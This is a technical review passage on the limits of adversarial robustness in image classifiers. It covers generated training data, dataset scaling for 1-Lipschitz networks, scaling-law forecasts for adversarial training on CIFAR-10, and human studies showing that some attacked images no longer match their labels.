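Most ordinary forms of data augmentation do not help robust training in this way. Gowal and colleagues suggest that altered copies stay too close to the originals. They took images blended by mixup and looked for each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other blends. In 90% of cases it was a training image. For images generated by a diffusion model, the nearest neighbour was a training image in 29% of cases and a test image in another 29%.

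Generated images still cannot replace new photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models*, a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised clean accuracy on that dataset from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, which contains Tiny-ImageNet and many more photographs, clean accuracy was 65.2% and robust accuracy was 31.3%.

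On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images and gained only 0.04 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. They compared two robust networks, so this result does not show how much accuracy either network lost compared with ordinary training.

### Doubling the training set

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of more real data by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets, so that every network got the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Training for longer on a fixed set helped much less.

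With the full training set, certified accuracy was about 62%. More data does not keep raising accuracy at the same rate. On MNIST, where accuracy is already high, the curve flattens, and on CIFAR-10 the gains from generated images shrank when the network stayed the same size. Even if every further doubling added 5 points, reaching 90% would take 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 million images. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite used a million generated images and had 78.1% certified accuracy, compared with about 84% if each doubling had added 5 points.

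They offer a simple reason why each doubling of the training set might add a similar amount. Suppose a prediction depends only on the nearest training image. The chance that the n-th image is closer to a given test image than all the earlier ones is 1/n. Adding up these chances from n to 2n gives about 0.69, whatever n is, so each doubling replaces the nearest image with a closer one about equally often.

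By the same reasoning, storing more images would be infeasible. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, based on how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. Finding a neighbour within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would then take at least 10^31 images. A robust classifier that learns from a realistic number of images therefore has to generalise over much larger distances.

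### Class information in weak directions

Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to find out how much class information in CIFAR-10 lies in differences small enough for an adversary to erase. This method describes each image by its position along 3,072 new directions instead of by its 3,072 colour values, and orders the directions by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the directions and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz one on the resulting images.

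| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified training accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The directions after the first 512 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these directions is 85% accurate. The 1-Lipschitz network does no better than chance on the same images. Given only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, an ordinary network is still 39% accurate.

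The last row of the table resembles the construction in Prach and Lampert's theorem, where strong features are hard to learn from and a tiny feature reveals the label. A classifier that uses only the 16 strongest directions can fit many training images robustly, but it predicts new ones poorly. Using the weak directions gives good predictions on new images but no robustness.

An ordinary network without the weakest directions still has 91% accuracy, a loss of only 3 points, so being unable to use them may not be the main reason robust networks lose clean accuracy. Directions 17 to 512 seem to matter more, since removing them cuts certified test accuracy from 62% to 35%. These 496 directions together account for 26% of the variance, so many of them may also be too weak for a robust network to use fully.

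### One architecture with two losses

Prach and Lampert also tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks lack the capacity to be robust. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network for 3,000 epochs, without data augmentation and with a loss that rewards large margins. Both fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified training accuracy even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

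These certificates are stronger evidence than the results of Yang and colleagues, who checked how robustly their networks fitted the images only with attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. But Prach and Lampert point out that fitting 50,000 images takes less capacity than fitting the whole distribution, so larger networks may be needed with more data.

They then designed a 1-Lipschitz architecture that could also be accurate in the ordinary sense. Its loss first divides the scores s by their own standard deviation plus a constant t:

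s / (std(s) + t)

Suppose two classes have scores of 0.03 and −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At t = 0, the scaled scores are 1 and −1. They would be the same if the original scores were ten times larger, so training doesn't reward larger margins. At t = 0.1, the scaled scores are about 0.23 and −0.23. They would be 0.75 and −0.75 if the original scores were ten times larger, so training does reward larger margins.

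| Constant t | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

No value of t gave good results on both measures. The two networks have the same architecture, so the architecture cannot be the cause of the 16.4-point drop in clean accuracy. The drop is also not a limit for Lipschitz networks in general. The best LipNeXt network, which is much larger and trained on generated images, has nearly the clean accuracy of the first network and a higher certified accuracy than the second.

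### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas to more than 200 training runs on CIFAR-10 to forecast how far extra data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy. They used eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, and 5 to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once. Seven versions of the generated data differed in quality, measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely.

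One of their formulas predicts the test loss of a network with N parameters trained on D images:

loss = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. A is 6.69, while B and E depend on image quality. For images as good as real ones, E is 0.48. For the best generator, it is about 0.56. The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5, so it combines performance on clean and attacked images. A separate straight-line fit converts it to accuracy under attack:

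accuracy = 1.258 − 0.750 × loss

The most robust network was a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million generated images, counting repeats. The three terms of its predicted loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to 0.70 and give a predicted accuracy of about 74%. Its measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The last term makes up most of the predicted loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it.

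With perfect images and unlimited scale, the loss falls to 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy, but it approaches this limit very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors in use in 2024.

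The forecast of 90% is less certain than the close fit suggests, because it extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude of computation. It also assumes perfect generated images, which nobody had. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to the same experiments that puts E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the limit to about 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets trained with TRADES, so a better training method could have a different limit. The researchers conclude that progress needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

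Some of their results already show that efficiency matters. The previous best model, from *Better Diffusion Models*, was too large for the amount of data it trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

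The RobustBench leader that Bunzel recorded in July 2026 has the same architecture as their best network and is 1.6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. This is compatible with the forecast of slow progress, but it is a weak test of the scaling law because the gain comes from MeanSparse, not from training a larger network on more data.

### People labelling attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit near 90% reflects a problem with the attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked version of each, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the unaltered version. OpenAI's GPT-4, which accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

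On average, people were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

This is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but that figure includes human errors that the attack didn't cause. A drop of 25 points on 2,629 images is about 660 extra errors, or 6.6% of the test set. The remaining 3% or so are errors that people would also make on the clean versions of these small, sometimes unclear photographs.

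Bartoldson and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which an attacked image was valid if at least two of the four judges, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as "dog" for an altered horse. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

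Three judges from one research group are a small and unusual sample. The estimate of 90.46% human accuracy may also be too high, because the attack targeted the network, and changes designed to fool people could lower accuracy further. But people might do better with larger images, because CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that a slight change to every pixel can alter much of what is visible.

### Perturbations that change the true class

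Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already described a related problem on MNIST. They studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, the reverse of the usual kind, in which the true class changes but the network's prediction does not.

For any image, some smallest change would make people assign it to another class. If the perturbation radius is larger than this change, a network whose prediction is constant within the radius must misclassify the changed image. A smaller radius avoids this error, but the network may then misclassify images with larger changes that people would ignore. A better measure of distance could in principle remove this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of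 different classes is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier could use it to label every image correctly.

To create such images automatically, they slightly rotated or shifted training digits of other classes, found the one closest to the original digit, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. They also made some by hand. An attempt counted as successful if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label.

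| ℓ∞ radius | Success rate, automatic | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On digits altered within that radius, its labels matched people's for only 60% of the examples made automatically and 12% of those made by hand. Its certificates were correct, but they guaranteed the original label on digits that people now read differently. Tramèr and colleagues also found that more robust networks' labels differed from people's more often.

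These results are another reason not to judge class separation from a dataset alone. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so an adversary who can change each image by up to 0.3 cannot make any two of them identical. Yet people read about a quarter of the digits differently after changes of at most 0.3. Images that people read as different digits can therefore be much closer together than any two training images of different classes.

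In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict to appear on harder tasks once networks became robust enough, and the CIFAR-10 human study suggests that it now has. A change that people cannot see is enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling a very robust one often requires changing the visible features that people also rely on.

### How much of the gap is an artefact

If an attack within the allowed radius makes a horse look like a dog to people, the correct label in the benchmark is still "horse". A network that sees exactly as people do would answer "dog" and be marked wrong. These errors come from the choice of perturbation ball.

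The 727 invalid images account for only part of the robust error, making up 28% of the 2,629 images that fooled the best network. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction slightly favours the network, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among its errors. At least one judge could recognise the original class in each of the other 1,902 images, so the network's mistakes on those are real failures.

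The invalid images also do not prove Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that perfect robust accuracy is impossible on the benchmark. A classifier could get a perfect score by giving the original label to every image in the ball, including those that people would label differently. It would then disagree with people, much like the certified MNIST network. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test images gave the original label almost every time under attack.

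Invalid images could also lower clean accuracy if they occur in training. Bartoldson and colleagues show that the ten-step attack used in adversarial training turns one test image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Training on such images with the label "horse" would teach the network to call some dog-like images horses. This would fit the finding of Wang, Ye and colleagues that smaller perturbations on images near the decision boundary can improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. But nobody has measured how many training images change class, and Bartoldson and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.
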